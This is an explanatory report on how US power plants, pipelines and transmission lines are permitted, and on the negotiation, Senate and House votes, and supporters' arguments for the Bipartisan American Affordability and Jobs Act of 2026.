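# Permitting reform for US power plants and transmission lines: the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026

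## How power plants and transmission lines are approved in the United States

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (the Act), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, changes how the US government approves power plants, transmission lines, pipelines and other infrastructure. It limits the scope and length of environmental reviews and the lawsuits that follow them, protects permits that agencies have already issued, and widens federal authority over certain large transmission projects, as Geman reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026). Much of the Act amends older statutes, so this section first describes the system those statutes had produced by late 2026.

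### When a project needs federal approval

The United States had no general federal permit for building a power plant. A company that wanted to put a gas plant, solar farm or batteries on private land dealt mostly with state and local bodies: depending on the state, a utility commission or siting board, a local zoning authority and a state environmental agency. Even the air permit for a gas plant, which the federal Clean Air Act requires, usually came from a state agency under a program that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved.

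A project may need federal approval because of its location or its type. A power line or solar farm on federal land needs a right-of-way from the agency that manages the land, most often the Bureau of Land Management or the Forest Service. This matters far more in Nevada, where the federal government owns about 80% of the land, than in Ohio. An offshore wind farm in federal waters, which for most states begin three nautical miles from the coast, needs a lease from the Interior Department. Filling a federally protected wetland requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. A developer whose project is likely to kill or harm an endangered animal needs a permit from one of the federal wildlife agencies to be safe from prosecution, even on private land.

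Some types of power plant need a federal license wherever they are built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales, licenses most nonfederal hydropower dams. It also approves interstate natural gas pipelines.

Small differences in a site plan can therefore determine whether a project needs federal approval. Suppose a developer leases 1,000 acres of private farmland for a solar farm. If the panels and access road avoid wetlands, and the wire to the nearest substation crosses only private land, the developer may never have to apply for a federal permit. If the road fills two acres of protected wetland, the developer needs a permit from the Army Corps. If the wire crosses a few miles of federal rangeland, the Bureau of Land Management has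 to grant a right-of-way. Either approval is a federal action, which triggers several other statutes. The broadest is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA).

### NEPA and its three levels of review

NEPA requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act, but it does not itself stop them from approving a project that would damage the environment. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes it as a procedural statute, under which an agency that has met the procedural requirements keeps its freedom over how to carry out a project.

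How hard the agency has to look depends on how large the effects are likely to be. There are three levels.

A **categorical exclusion** is a class of actions that needs neither of the two longer reviews, because the agency has found that such actions normally have no significant effect. Each agency keeps its own list and can sometimes adopt another agency's exclusion. Before using an exclusion, the agency checks for extraordinary circumstances at the site, such as an unusually sensitive habitat. Congress can also create an exclusion by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*, these exclusions cover the vast majority of agency actions that fall under NEPA.

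An **environmental assessment** is a shorter review that an agency uses to decide whether a full impact statement is needed. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* calls it a preliminary step, but for many projects the review ends there because the agency concludes that the effects will not be significant and issues a "finding of no significant impact."

An **environmental impact statement** is the longest form of review, for actions with significant environmental effects. It must analyze the proposed action and alternatives to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress* (2023) explains. For a transmission line, the alternatives might include other routes and not building the line. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and publishes a final version before deciding. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of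 2023 set a deadline of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement, with room for extensions.

The long environmental impact statements that dominate arguments about permitting are a small share of all NEPA reviews. But big projects tend to get these statements, and counting reviews gives a 500-mile power line the same weight as a repaved parking lot.

The rules under NEPA were already changing before the Act. For nearly five decades, the Council on Environmental Quality, a small office within the Executive Office of the President, maintained government-wide NEPA regulations that agencies and courts routinely applied. The Council rescinded all of them on April 11, 2025, after a series of court decisions and an executive order (Congressional Research Service, 2025). That left the statute and each agency's own procedures, so a developer who needed approvals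 from several agencies could no longer rely on one common set of regulations.

NEPA is enforced through lawsuits, since no agency enforces it against the others. Opponents of a project argue that the agency overlooked an effect or an alternative. A judge who agrees can send the decision back for more study and can cancel the permit in the meantime. This gives agencies a reason to write long documents, since a missing analysis makes a decision easier to attack. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer much more to agencies about which effects and alternatives to study.

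### Water, wildlife and historic sites

Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, one of the two sections of the law that matter most for energy projects, requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers before anyone puts dredged or fill material into protected waters, including many wetlands. The Corps issues general permits for whole classes of routine work with small effects and reviews larger projects individually. The EPA can prohibit putting dredged or fill material at a particular site.

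Under Section 401, a federal agency cannot issue a license or permit for a project that may discharge into protected waters until the state certifies that the discharge will meet water quality requirements or waives its right to do so. The state can attach conditions to its certification or refuse it, which blocks the federal license or permit. In 2016, New York refused to certify the Constitution gas pipeline, which FERC had already approved.

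Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires a federal agency to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service before it issues a permit that may affect a listed species. Unlike NEPA, Section 7 also limits what the agency can approve, because the agency must make sure that its action is not likely to jeopardize the species' survival or destroy habitat that the government has designated as critical.

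Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires an agency to consider how a project would affect historic places, including sites of religious and cultural importance to Native American tribes. The agency consults state and tribal preservation officers and looks for ways to avoid or reduce harm. If it finds none, it can still approve the project.

Different offices can conduct these reviews at the same time. Each review has its own record and its own grounds for a lawsuit, so a project that clears NEPA review can still be blocked over its effects on wetlands.

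### Why states approve power lines and FERC approves gas pipelines

Siting authority is the power to decide where a line or plant may be built, including the power to take land for it. States have held most of this authority over electricity transmission, so a line across three states may need approval from all three, and from local or tribal governments along the way. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026) describes the dispute over this arrangement. Critics say it adds time and uncertainty and lets one state block a line that its neighbors want. Defenders say states know the land better and should each be able to judge a project by the interests of their own citizens. Both arguments have force when a line crosses a state without delivering much power there, because the residents get the towers while most of the benefit goes elsewhere.

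Under the Natural Gas Act, by contrast, the developer of an interstate gas pipeline applies to FERC for a certificate that includes the power to take private land along the route. States do not separately decide whether the pipeline should be built, but they keep authority over water quality, as the Constitution case showed.

The difference is largely historical. When Congress wrote the Federal Power Act in 1935, most utilities generated power fairly close to their customers, and the law gave the federal commission control over interstate rates but not over the routes of power lines. Gas fields in Texas and Oklahoma, however, were far from the cities of the Northeast and Midwest. Congress put interstate gas pipelines under federal regulation in 1938 and added the power to take land for them in the 1940s.

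In 2005 Congress tried to give FERC a fallback role in approving power lines, usually called backstop siting authority. The Secretary of Energy would first designate a "national interest" corridor where the grid was congested. If a state had withheld approval of a line in that corridor for more than a year, FERC could then issue the permit itself.

Two court rulings greatly weakened this backstop authority. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that FERC could step in when a state had failed to act but not when it had rejected a project, which is the most obvious case for a backstop. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit threw out the Energy Department's first two corridors because the department had not consulted the states adequately. No Secretary of Energy has designated a corridor since.

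Congress amended the authority in 2021 to deal with both problems. FERC may approve lines that fail to win state approval, but does not have to, and the Congressional Research Service calls this a "second chance" for those lines. In May 2024 the Energy Department listed ten possible corridors, and that December it cut the list to three: one in the Dakotas and Nebraska, one across Colorado, New Mexico and Oklahoma, and one under Lake Erie to Canada. As of late April 2026 it had made none of them final, so FERC had never used its siting power over transmission lines, more than twenty years after Congress created it. It is hard to say whether the 2021 version would have worked, because no project went through it.

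### Grid regions, cost allocation and the interconnection queue

A developer with every permit may still be unable to build. Someone has to plan and pay for a transmission line, and a new power plant needs permission to connect to the grid. These steps are not permits in the ordinary sense, but much of the argument over "permitting reform" for transmission is about them.

The US grid is divided into regions that plan transmission separately. In some, such as the mid-Atlantic region run by the grid operator PJM, an independent organization operates the transmission system for many utilities. In others, including most of the Southeast, the utilities operate it themselves. FERC's Order No. 1000, issued in 2011, required utilities to take part in planning within their region and to coordinate with neighboring regions, but not to plan jointly with them. Developers have built few interregional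 lines (lines that connect two of these regions) since then.

The need for more transmission capacity between regions varies by place. In 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid, estimated that regions would need to be able to exchange another 35 gigawatts of power to avoid shortages in extreme conditions. Of this, 14 gigawatts would link most of Texas with its neighbors, and 13 of the 23 US regions studied needed no addition. The corporation considered only reliability and did not compare the cost of new lines with their benefits. It noted that more power plants or lower demand at peak times could also fill the gap.

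Cost allocation determines which customers pay for a transmission line and how much. Under Order No. 1000, each group's share must be "at least roughly commensurate with estimated benefits", and customers who get no benefit should pay nothing. For example, if a $1 billion line saves customers in one region $1.2 billion on electricity and customers in another $800 million, the first region would pay about $600 million and the second about $400 million, through charges on their electricity bills.

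Deciding what counts as a benefit is hard. Planners usually count what they can easily measure, such as cheaper power for a particular utility's customers. A line may also prevent blackouts during a once-in-a-decade winter storm, but it is much harder to estimate in advance how much that is worth and who will benefit. Supporters of a broader count say that the usual method overlooks lines with several kinds of value. Opponents say that it could make people pay for benefits they never receive. Disagreement over which benefits to count can stall a line even after two states have approved it.

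The interconnection queue is the list of projects that have asked to connect to the grid and are waiting to be studied. The grid operator or utility models what would happen if a new plant began sending power into the system at a given point. If the plant would overload existing equipment, the operator or utility identifies the upgrades needed and estimates their cost. The developer usually pays much of that cost and may drop out if it is too high, which can change the study results for other projects in the queue that were counting on the same upgrades.

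FERC sets the rules for connecting to the grid in most of the country, but joining the queue does not in itself trigger a NEPA review. A solar farm on private farmland, with no wetlands or federal land involved, must still wait in the queue. A faster connection study could help such a project considerably, but a faster federal environmental review would not.

### The parts of the Act

The Act deals with nearly all of these subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) counted seven titles in the version of the bill that four senators introduced in September. In early November, the same senators released a substitute amendment, a revised full text that the Senate took up in place of the September version. The substitute added a title on nuclear licensing and another on miscellaneous environmental matters.

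The table follows the contents list of that amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, but leaves out Division C, a short tax provision on damages from lawsuits over sexual acts. That provision was the original subject of H.R. 2347, the House bill that the Senate put the permitting text into.

| Part | Subject | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Division A, Title I | NEPA | Which actions need review and at what level; timing of reviews; lawsuits; the Council on Environmental Quality |
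| Division A, Title II | Clean Water Act | State certification under section 401; fill permits under section 404; lawsuits |
| Division A, Title III | Endangered Species Act | Timelines for section 7 consultation; a larger role for states; decisions on listing species |
| Division A, Title IV | Project certainty | Limits on an agency's power to revoke, suspend or stall permits; fair treatment of specific types of project |
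| Division A, Title V | Nuclear licensing | Hearings; uranium enrichment plants; deadlines |
| Division A, Title VI | Other environmental matters | Wildfire emissions; cleanup of polluted former industrial sites |
| Division B, Title I | Electric transmission | Federal permits for lines; planning; competition to build lines; interconnection queues; protection of other customers from data center costs |
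| Division B, Title II | Energy permitting | Renewable energy, oil and gas, geothermal, hydropower and offshore projects; deadlines for lawsuits |
| Division B, Title III | Historic preservation | Section 106 reviews; funding for preservation work, including tribal officers |

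## How the bill was negotiated, passed and signed

In the four years before the Act, Congress repeatedly tried to pass a broad permitting law, and lawmakers kept returning to the same trade. Republicans wanted shorter environmental reviews and fewer lawsuits, especially for pipelines and other fossil fuel projects. Democrats wanted more transmission lines, because the best sites for wind and solar farms are often far from the cities that would use the power. Neither party could pass its half alone, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and neither held 60 seats.

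### Three attempts from 2022 to 2024

In the summer of 2022, Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia gave his fellow Democrats the vote they needed for the Inflation Reduction Act, which included large subsidies for clean energy. In return, Democratic leaders promised him a permitting bill. The text he released that September set a two-year target for major environmental reviews and gave opponents 150 days to sue. It also ordered agencies to approve the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas pipeline that starts in West Virginia, and widened FERC's power to approve transmission lines in the national interest.

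The bill lost votes in both parties. Many Republicans favored faster permitting but were angry about the Inflation Reduction Act and did not want to reward Manchin for it, and some disliked the federal role in siting power lines. Progressive Democrats objected to the pipeline and the shorter reviews. On September 27 Manchin pulled his text from a spending bill that Congress had to pass. In December he offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but the amendment failed 47-47.

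The 2023 changes to NEPA became law only as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. House Republicans brought their NEPA proposals to those talks and got much of what they wanted: the one-year and two-year deadlines, page limits for reviews, and approval of the Mountain Valley Pipeline. Some Democrats had asked for a rule that neighboring grid regions must be able to exchange a minimum amount of power. They got a study of the need instead, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation finished in 2024. So Republicans had already won part of their side of the trade, while Democrats had almost nothing on transmission.

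Manchin, by then an independent, tried again in July 2024 with John Barrasso of Wyoming, the senior Republican on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Their Energy Permitting Reform Act (S. 4753) came closest to an even trade between the parties. It shortened the time allowed to sue, required regular sales of offshore oil and gas leases and set a deadline for decisions on exports of liquefied natural gas. It offered Democrats federal approval of important interstate transmission lines, joint planning between regions and rules on who would pay. The committee approved it 15-4.

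Manchin's 2024 permitting bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. It changed NEPA only slightly, and Bruce Westerman of Arkansas, the Republican chair of the House Natural Resources Committee, wanted much bigger changes. Many environmental groups opposed the oil and gas provisions. After the November election Republicans also had a reason to wait, since they would soon control the White House and both chambers. Talks ended in December without a deal, and Manchin retired a few weeks later.

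### The SPEED Act

Westerman took the lead in the next Congress and wrote the SPEED Act (H.R. 4776) with Jared Golden, a Democrat from Maine. The bill dealt almost entirely with NEPA. It narrowed the effects that an agency had to study, cut the time to sue to 150 days, and required courts that found a review flawed to send it back to the agency while leaving the permit in force. Westerman and Golden also added limits on an agency's power to take back a permit it had issued, a newer Democratic demand prompted by the Trump administration's moves against wind and solar projects.

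Shortly before the final vote, Republicans who opposed offshore wind won an amendment that weakened those limits by letting the administration continue action it had already begun against offshore wind projects. The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and battery companies, then withdrew its support. Its members saw the amendment as removing protection from the projects in the most immediate danger.

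The House passed the SPEED Act 221-196 on December 18, 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025) reported. Only eleven Democrats voted for it. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so any permitting bill would need the support of at least seven members of the Democratic caucus to pass the Senate. The SPEED Act offered them no transmission provisions and, after the amendment, only a weak guarantee for wind. The senators who led the two relevant committees had already begun negotiating their own broader bill.

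### The wind dispute and the Senate talks

Those negotiations stopped almost at once. On December 22, four days after the House vote, the Interior Department halted work on five offshore wind farms already under construction off the Atlantic coast, citing national security. All five had their federal permits. The lead Democratic negotiators, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, suspended the talks the same day.

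Their objection went beyond those five projects. Democrats were being asked to accept weaker environmental reviews in exchange for faster permits, but a faster permit was worth little to a wind developer if the administration could suspend it halfway through construction. From then on, protecting permits mattered to them about as much as transmission did. Federal judges allowed work to resume on all five wind farms in January and early February, and the two senators returned to the talks on March 5, 2026.

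The negotiators took seven more months to produce a bill, and the talks nearly collapsed more than once. The four sponsors announced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on September 30 (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026, *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*). They were the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Environment and Public Works Committee (EPW), which handles NEPA and the water and wildlife laws, and their counterparts on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee (ENR), which handles transmission and energy on federal land.

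Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chaired EPW, represents West Virginia, a major gas producer that depends on pipelines to reach customers in other states. She had long wanted to limit states' use of their power over water quality to block such projects. Mike Lee, the Republican who chaired ENR, represents Utah, where the federal government owns nearly two-thirds of the land, so NEPA reviews can delay many kinds of project. He complained that the existing system took too long, cost too much and left builders uncertain.

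Heinrich, the senior Democrat on ENR, needed the bill to address transmission. His state, New Mexico, has far more wind than it can use, and SunZia, a line built to carry its wind power to Arizona, had spent about 17 years in planning and permitting. He also wanted data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Whitehouse, his counterpart on EPW, is one of the Senate's most persistent advocates of action on climate change, and one of the five halted wind farms was meant to supply his state. According to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026), he wanted a law that would lead to more renewable energy. That required some protection from the administration that would carry it out.

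### What the substitute amendment changed

Democrats won control of the next Congress in the midterm elections on November 3, and the bill would die if it did not pass both chambers by January 3. Some Democrats wanted to wait and write a better one. Democrats who supported the bill answered that Trump would not sign a version changed much further in their favor (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*).

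On November 7 the sponsors released the substitute amendment. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment* described its contents as "clarifying, conforming, and technical edits." Many of the changes fit that description, but several listed in the ENR and EPW Democrats' itemized summary went further, altering who could sue, what they had to prove and what they could win.

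Some of the changes strengthened permit protection and others weakened it. The sponsors added "vacate," "remand" and "reopen" to the list of things an agency may do to a permit only in specified circumstances, which closed some possible ways around the limits. If a court had already blocked an agency's action against a project, as happened with the offshore wind farms, the agency would now need a court order before acting against it again. But the sponsors also added harm to human health and the environment to the reasons that can justify action against a permit, and they restricted protection to projects that hold every federal permit they need. A developer would have to prove bad faith to collect additional damages. Any settlement would need a court's approval, and the money would go toward building the project.

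A separate provision lets developers challenge an agency that treats one type of project worse than others. The sponsors lengthened its comparison period from five years to ten. They also replaced "improper" denials with "bad faith" denials, which are harder to prove, and let the government offer a lawful reason for the pattern.

Under the substitute, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. would hear NEPA claims about agency regulations, projects under the Natural Gas Act or Federal Power Act, and projects with no physical location. The appeals court for the area where a project is located would hear the rest. The September bill had limited lawsuits to people who took part in the public comment period, and the substitute exempted projects whose comment periods had taken place before the law took effect. Without that exemption, some people could have lost the right to sue because they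 had not commented before the law required it. The substitute also let a state or tribal agency lead a review in some cases where federal law had given it authority to conduct one.

States got back some of their power over water quality. The sponsors dropped a requirement that a state's conditions be consistent with those of the federal permit, and made clear that the state decides which conditions are necessary to meet water quality requirements. A state could also refuse certification because an application was incomplete. The September bill let states take over some consultation work on endangered species from the federal wildlife agencies. Under the substitute, a developer could still choose the federal agency, and the federal government would have to end the arrangement if a state did the work badly.

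The substitute also added the title on nuclear licensing. It revised the historic-preservation text because tribes had objected that the September version weakened their right to be consulted about projects that affect sites important to them. Heinrich said the new version would strengthen consultation, but Huntington (2026), in *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate*, reported that many tribes still accused the bill's authors of stripping consultation requirements. The bill later lost at least one vote over this dispute.

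### The Senate votes

Trump endorsed the bill on November 8, writing that it would "codify our America First Energy Agenda." *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker by More Than Just Parks, which opposes the bill, quoted that line as a warning. The Senate began voting on November 9, using the House tax bill, H.R. 2347, as the vehicle.

| Date | Chamber and question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Senate: end debate on whether to take up H.R. 2347 (60 votes needed) | 73-25 |
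| November 10 | Senate: take up the bill | 62-21 |
| November 16 | Senate: end debate on the substitute amendment (60 needed) | 70-27 |
| November 18 | Senate: waive a budget rule (60 needed) | 70-26 |
| November 18 | Senate: adopt the substitute amendment | 69-27 |
| November 18 | Senate: end debate on the bill (60 needed) | 65-31 |
| November 19 | Senate: pass the bill | 62-33 |
| December 1 | House: adopt the rule for debate | 213-210 |
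| December 1 | House: agree to the Senate's text | 249-176 |

The first vote, 73-25 (U.S. Senate, *Recent Floor Activity*, 2026), overstated support for the bill itself, since some senators were willing to debate it in the hope of changing it. Seventeen senators missed the November 10 vote (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026), so the 62-21 result does not necessarily mean that support had dropped sharply.

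Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat who opposed the bill, prompted the budget vote. He argued that the substitute broke a Senate rule against adding to the deficit, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Waives Its Deficit Rule for the Permitting Bill* (2026). He said the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and he cited outside groups that feared tens of billions if a president canceled projects and the Treasury had to compensate their developers. Capito moved to waive the rule, and 70 senators agreed.

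The Senate voted on no amendments except the substitute, which it adopted. *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (Henderson, 2026), drawing on Roll Call's reporting, attributes this to a procedural standoff. Merkley and Ron Wyden, the other Oregon Democrat, wanted simple-majority votes on some of their proposals. Republicans refused, so the two would not agree to limit debate. Wyden's proposal would have banned data centers on federal public land, and Merkley's would have denied them the bill's permit protection.

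The Senate also did not vote on four proposals from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, to protect landowners from having their property taken for transmission lines. On the last day, senators objected to a late package of changes from the bill's managers, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026). The substitute that the Senate had adopted on November 18 therefore became the final text.

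The lack of amendments seems to have affected the final vote. Six Democrats who had voted to end debate on the substitute on November 16 voted against the bill three days later: Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand, Andy Kim, Jon Ossoff, Jeanne Shaheen and Raphael Warnock. Bommarito Consulting noted that a senator's motive can't be inferred from a switch between votes on two different questions. But Warnock said he had hoped amendments would address Georgians' concerns about clean air, clean water and local input on data centers. He expected that the next Congress could negotiate a better bill.

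The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on the night of November 19, with five senators not voting. The U.S. Senate roll call lists 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and Angus King, an independent from Maine, in favor. It lists 30 Democrats, the independent Bernie Sanders and two Republicans, Hawley and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, against. Hawley and Rounds objected to the expansion of federal power over transmission, the part of the trade Republicans had always found hardest to accept.

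Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, voted yes, but less than a third of his party voted with him. Democrats from the same state disagreed even where the state had a direct interest in the bill. New Mexico's other senator, Ben Ray Luján, voted against Heinrich's bill. In Nevada, where much of the land is federal, Jacky Rosen voted for it and Catherine Cortez Masto voted against it. Cortez Masto had helped write some provisions, but her office said she opposed the final text because its historic-preservation changes undermined tribal sovereignty and consultation.

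### The House votes and the signing

Speaker Mike Johnson had two ways to bring the bill to the House floor. Under a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, the bill would need two-thirds of the votes, or 289 if all 433 members voted. Otherwise, the House would first have to adopt a "rule," a resolution that sets the terms of debate. That required only a simple majority, but members of the minority party almost always vote against the majority's rules, even for bills they like. Johnson would have to rely on Republicans to adopt the rule and could then seek Democratic votes for the bill itself.

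He chose to use a rule, which made attendance a problem. Republicans held 218 seats, and some members who had lost their races in November no longer attended reliably. In mid-November, their absences forced leaders to scrap most of one day's votes and cancel another day's session (Dupree, 2026, *GOP struggles continue in lame duck session*). On the morning of December 1, it was still unclear whether enough Republicans would be there, according to *The Big Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill Is Headed to Trump’s Desk* (Heatmap News, 2026).

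The rule passed 213-210. Six Republicans and four Democrats were absent. Golden, who was about to retire from Congress, was the only Democrat to vote for it, and Victoria Spartz of Indiana was the only Republican to vote against it. If two supporters had voted no instead, the rule would have failed and the bill would have been stopped, at least for that day.

The House passed the bill a few hours later, 249-176. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had urged his members to vote no, arguing among other things that the bill weakened environmental laws too much. Forty-six Democrats voted for it anyway, including James Clyburn and Steny Hoyer, both former members of the party's leadership (Chastain, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans*). Some Republicans opposed the bill, so if those 46 Democrats had voted no, it would have failed with 203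 votes, ten short of a majority of those voting.

The House had agreed to the Senate's text unchanged, so the bill went straight to the president. Trump signed it on Thursday, December 3, at the headquarters of the Interior Department, the agency that had halted the five wind farms a year earlier. He promised the largest boom in infrastructure investment since the creation of the interstate highways, and his administration put the new energy investment at $1.5 trillion, Portuondo reported. There was already disagreement over how much of that would go to the renewable projects Whitehouse had in mind. The day before the signing, the EPA had separately issued a rule sharply limiting states' oversight of pipelines, mines and other energy projects under the Clean Water Act.

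## The case for the Act

Supporters of the Act wanted the United States to build infrastructure faster, but they disagreed about what to build. *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reported that advocates of both clean energy and fossil fuels backed the Act. Construction unions, business groups and several think tanks also supported it for their own reasons.

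### Wind, solar and batteries

Whitehouse promised that the bill would "flood the grid with clean, affordable energy," in a press release quoted by Schiller (2026), in *A bill in Congress would speed up project approval*. The bill also speeds up gas pipelines, but wind, solar and storage made up 95% of the projects waiting to connect to the grid, according to the American Clean Power Association's mid-2025 statement, *Final Passage of Congressional Budget Bill*. If nearly all the waiting projects are clean, a law that speeds up every project equally will mostly add clean power. Backers therefore argued that the bill would help renewables and the grid more than fossil fuels, as Canary Media's *Permitting reform is a big, controversial bet* reported.

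The 95% figure probably overstates the point, because developers often enter the queue with speculative projects, most of which eventually drop out. The association's count of finished plants is better evidence. It shows that clean sources supplied 93% of the capacity that came online in 2024. But that was before Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar in July 2025, and neither number covers pipelines or gas export terminals, which the Act may also speed up.

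Besides new transmission lines, clean-energy developers wanted protection from the Trump administration. In July 2025 an Interior Department memo required several layers of approval, up to the Secretary, for every solar project on federal land or in need of a federal right-of-way. SEIA, the solar industry's trade association, estimated a year later that political attacks had put more than 450 solar projects at risk, accounting for over 36% of all planned new US power capacity. SEIA has an interest in a high estimate, and projects "at risk" may still go ahead.

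Many of those projects were still waiting for approval, so a rule against revoking permits would not be enough to help them. According to SEIA's account of the hearing, its president, Abigail Ross Hopper, therefore asked senators for equal treatment of all energy sources as well as secure permits and faster transmission. The American Clean Power Association had taken a similar position when it stopped supporting the SPEED Act. Its chief executive, Jason Grumet, said in *ACP Statement on House Natural Resources Committee Amendment to SPEED Act* (2025) that its support had always depended on fixing the system for every energy source.

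Supporters who care most about climate change accepted that the Act would also lead to some new fossil fuel projects and some environmental damage. Bittle and Corona (2026), in *The bipartisan energy bill tearing the climate movement apart*, describe an old division between people who focus on blocking fossil fuels and people who focus on building replacements. The second group reasons that an existing gas plant keeps running until something replaces it, and the replacement needs permits, so slow approvals tend to protect existing plants.

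### Pipelines, mines and rules that outlast a president

Oil and gas companies had asked for many of the Act's main features well before the four senators released their bill. In a policy paper, the American Petroleum Institute (2025), the industry's main lobby, accused opponents of using NEPA and the Clean Water Act to stall projects at every stage. It asked for narrower reviews and enforceable deadlines, including for states. Speaker Mike Johnson described the finished law in similar terms, saying in his office's *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) that it would set firm deadlines, stop activists from "weaponizing the courts" and keep agencies from canceling permits for political reasons.

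The administration was already shortening reviews without Congress. By June 2026, more than 60 agencies and departments had changed their NEPA procedures or were changing them, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). A later president could order those agencies to reverse the changes, but undoing the Act would require a new law, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

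Democrats insisted on permit protection, but it is also useful to fossil fuel companies. On his first day as president, in January 2021, Joe Biden revoked the permit for Keystone XL, an oil pipeline from Canada that was already under construction. A pipeline that takes several years to permit and build will probably go through at least one presidential election before it is finished. Its investors therefore have the same reason as a wind farm's investors to want a permit that the next administration can't easily revoke.

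Mining companies wanted a narrower change that would make it easier to put waste rock and processing plants on federal land near their mines. In 2022 a federal appeals court had made it harder to put waste on such land if it has no proven minerals. The September bill would have created a new category for these supporting facilities and allowed hardrock mining on some land that the government had bought, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026).

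The White House may have given up less in this trade than Democrats hoped. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expected the administration to find other ways to limit clean energy, according to *What the permitting reform bill could do for renewable energy* (DiGangi, 2026). If that happens, gas and mining projects would get most of the benefit of faster approvals while Trump is president, and more wind and solar projects would benefit only under a later president.

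### Jobs and lower costs

Construction unions had a simpler reason to support the Act. Their members build gas plants, reactors, wind farms and power lines, so they gain if total construction rises. In *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026), the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers told members that deadlines would end years of waiting for permits, that approved projects would stay approved, and that there would be more work on gas, nuclear, carbon capture and industrial plants. The Laborers' union, which represents about 540,000 construction workers, also urged the House to pass the bill, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Laborers' union urges House to pass Senate-approved permitting bill* (2026). Construction employers and unions both said the law would improve project timelines without giving up environmental protections, according to Phillips (2026) in *Construction groups applaud passage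 of bipartisan permitting act*.

One important construction union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, had not yet endorsed the bill a week after its release, according to Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026), which noted that the union tends to align with utilities. That may explain the hesitation, because the September text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), included a ban on the right of first refusal, which lets an existing utility build a planned line in its territory before any competitor may bid.

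Several large unions outside construction opposed the bill. Johnson (2026), in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*, lists unions representing dockworkers, flight attendants, nurses and teachers, as well as several public-employee unions. Few of their members would work on the new projects, and some feared losing jobs because of data centers the bill might help companies build.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led a coalition of nearly 1,000 business organizations, argued more broadly that delays and lawsuits had made infrastructure more expensive to build. Manufacturers pay for permitting delays when they expand a factory, and again through their power bills if new plants and lines are finished late. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, cites a March 2026 analysis by the National Association of Manufacturers and the Foundation for American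 Innovation that estimated permitting delays cost manufacturers at least $7.9 billion a year. That is only about 0.3% of what US manufacturing adds to the economy each year.

Jarrod Agen, who leads the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, said the law would raise both wages and savings, according to *Trump will sign a bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. Construction wages could rise fairly soon, but electricity bills would take longer to fall because companies would first have to build the plants and lines, and customers would have to pay for them.

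### The $1.5 trillion estimate

Portuondo linked the administration's claim of $1.5 trillion in new energy investment to a December 1 White House release, *President Trump’s Historic Permitting Reform Legislation Will Lower Costs, Unleash American Energy* (2026). The Associated Press story reports the number but not who calculated it or how.

The number probably comes from *Unlocking US federal permitting*, a 2025 study by the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey estimated that infrastructure projects worth $240 billion to $280 billion enter federal permitting each year in eight sectors, and that they spend an average of four to five years there, weighted by project value. Multiplying the yearly amount by the wait gives the total value of projects in permitting at any one time. For example, $260 billion a year with a five-year wait gives $1.3 trillion. McKinsey's own range was $1.1 trillion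 to $1.5 trillion.

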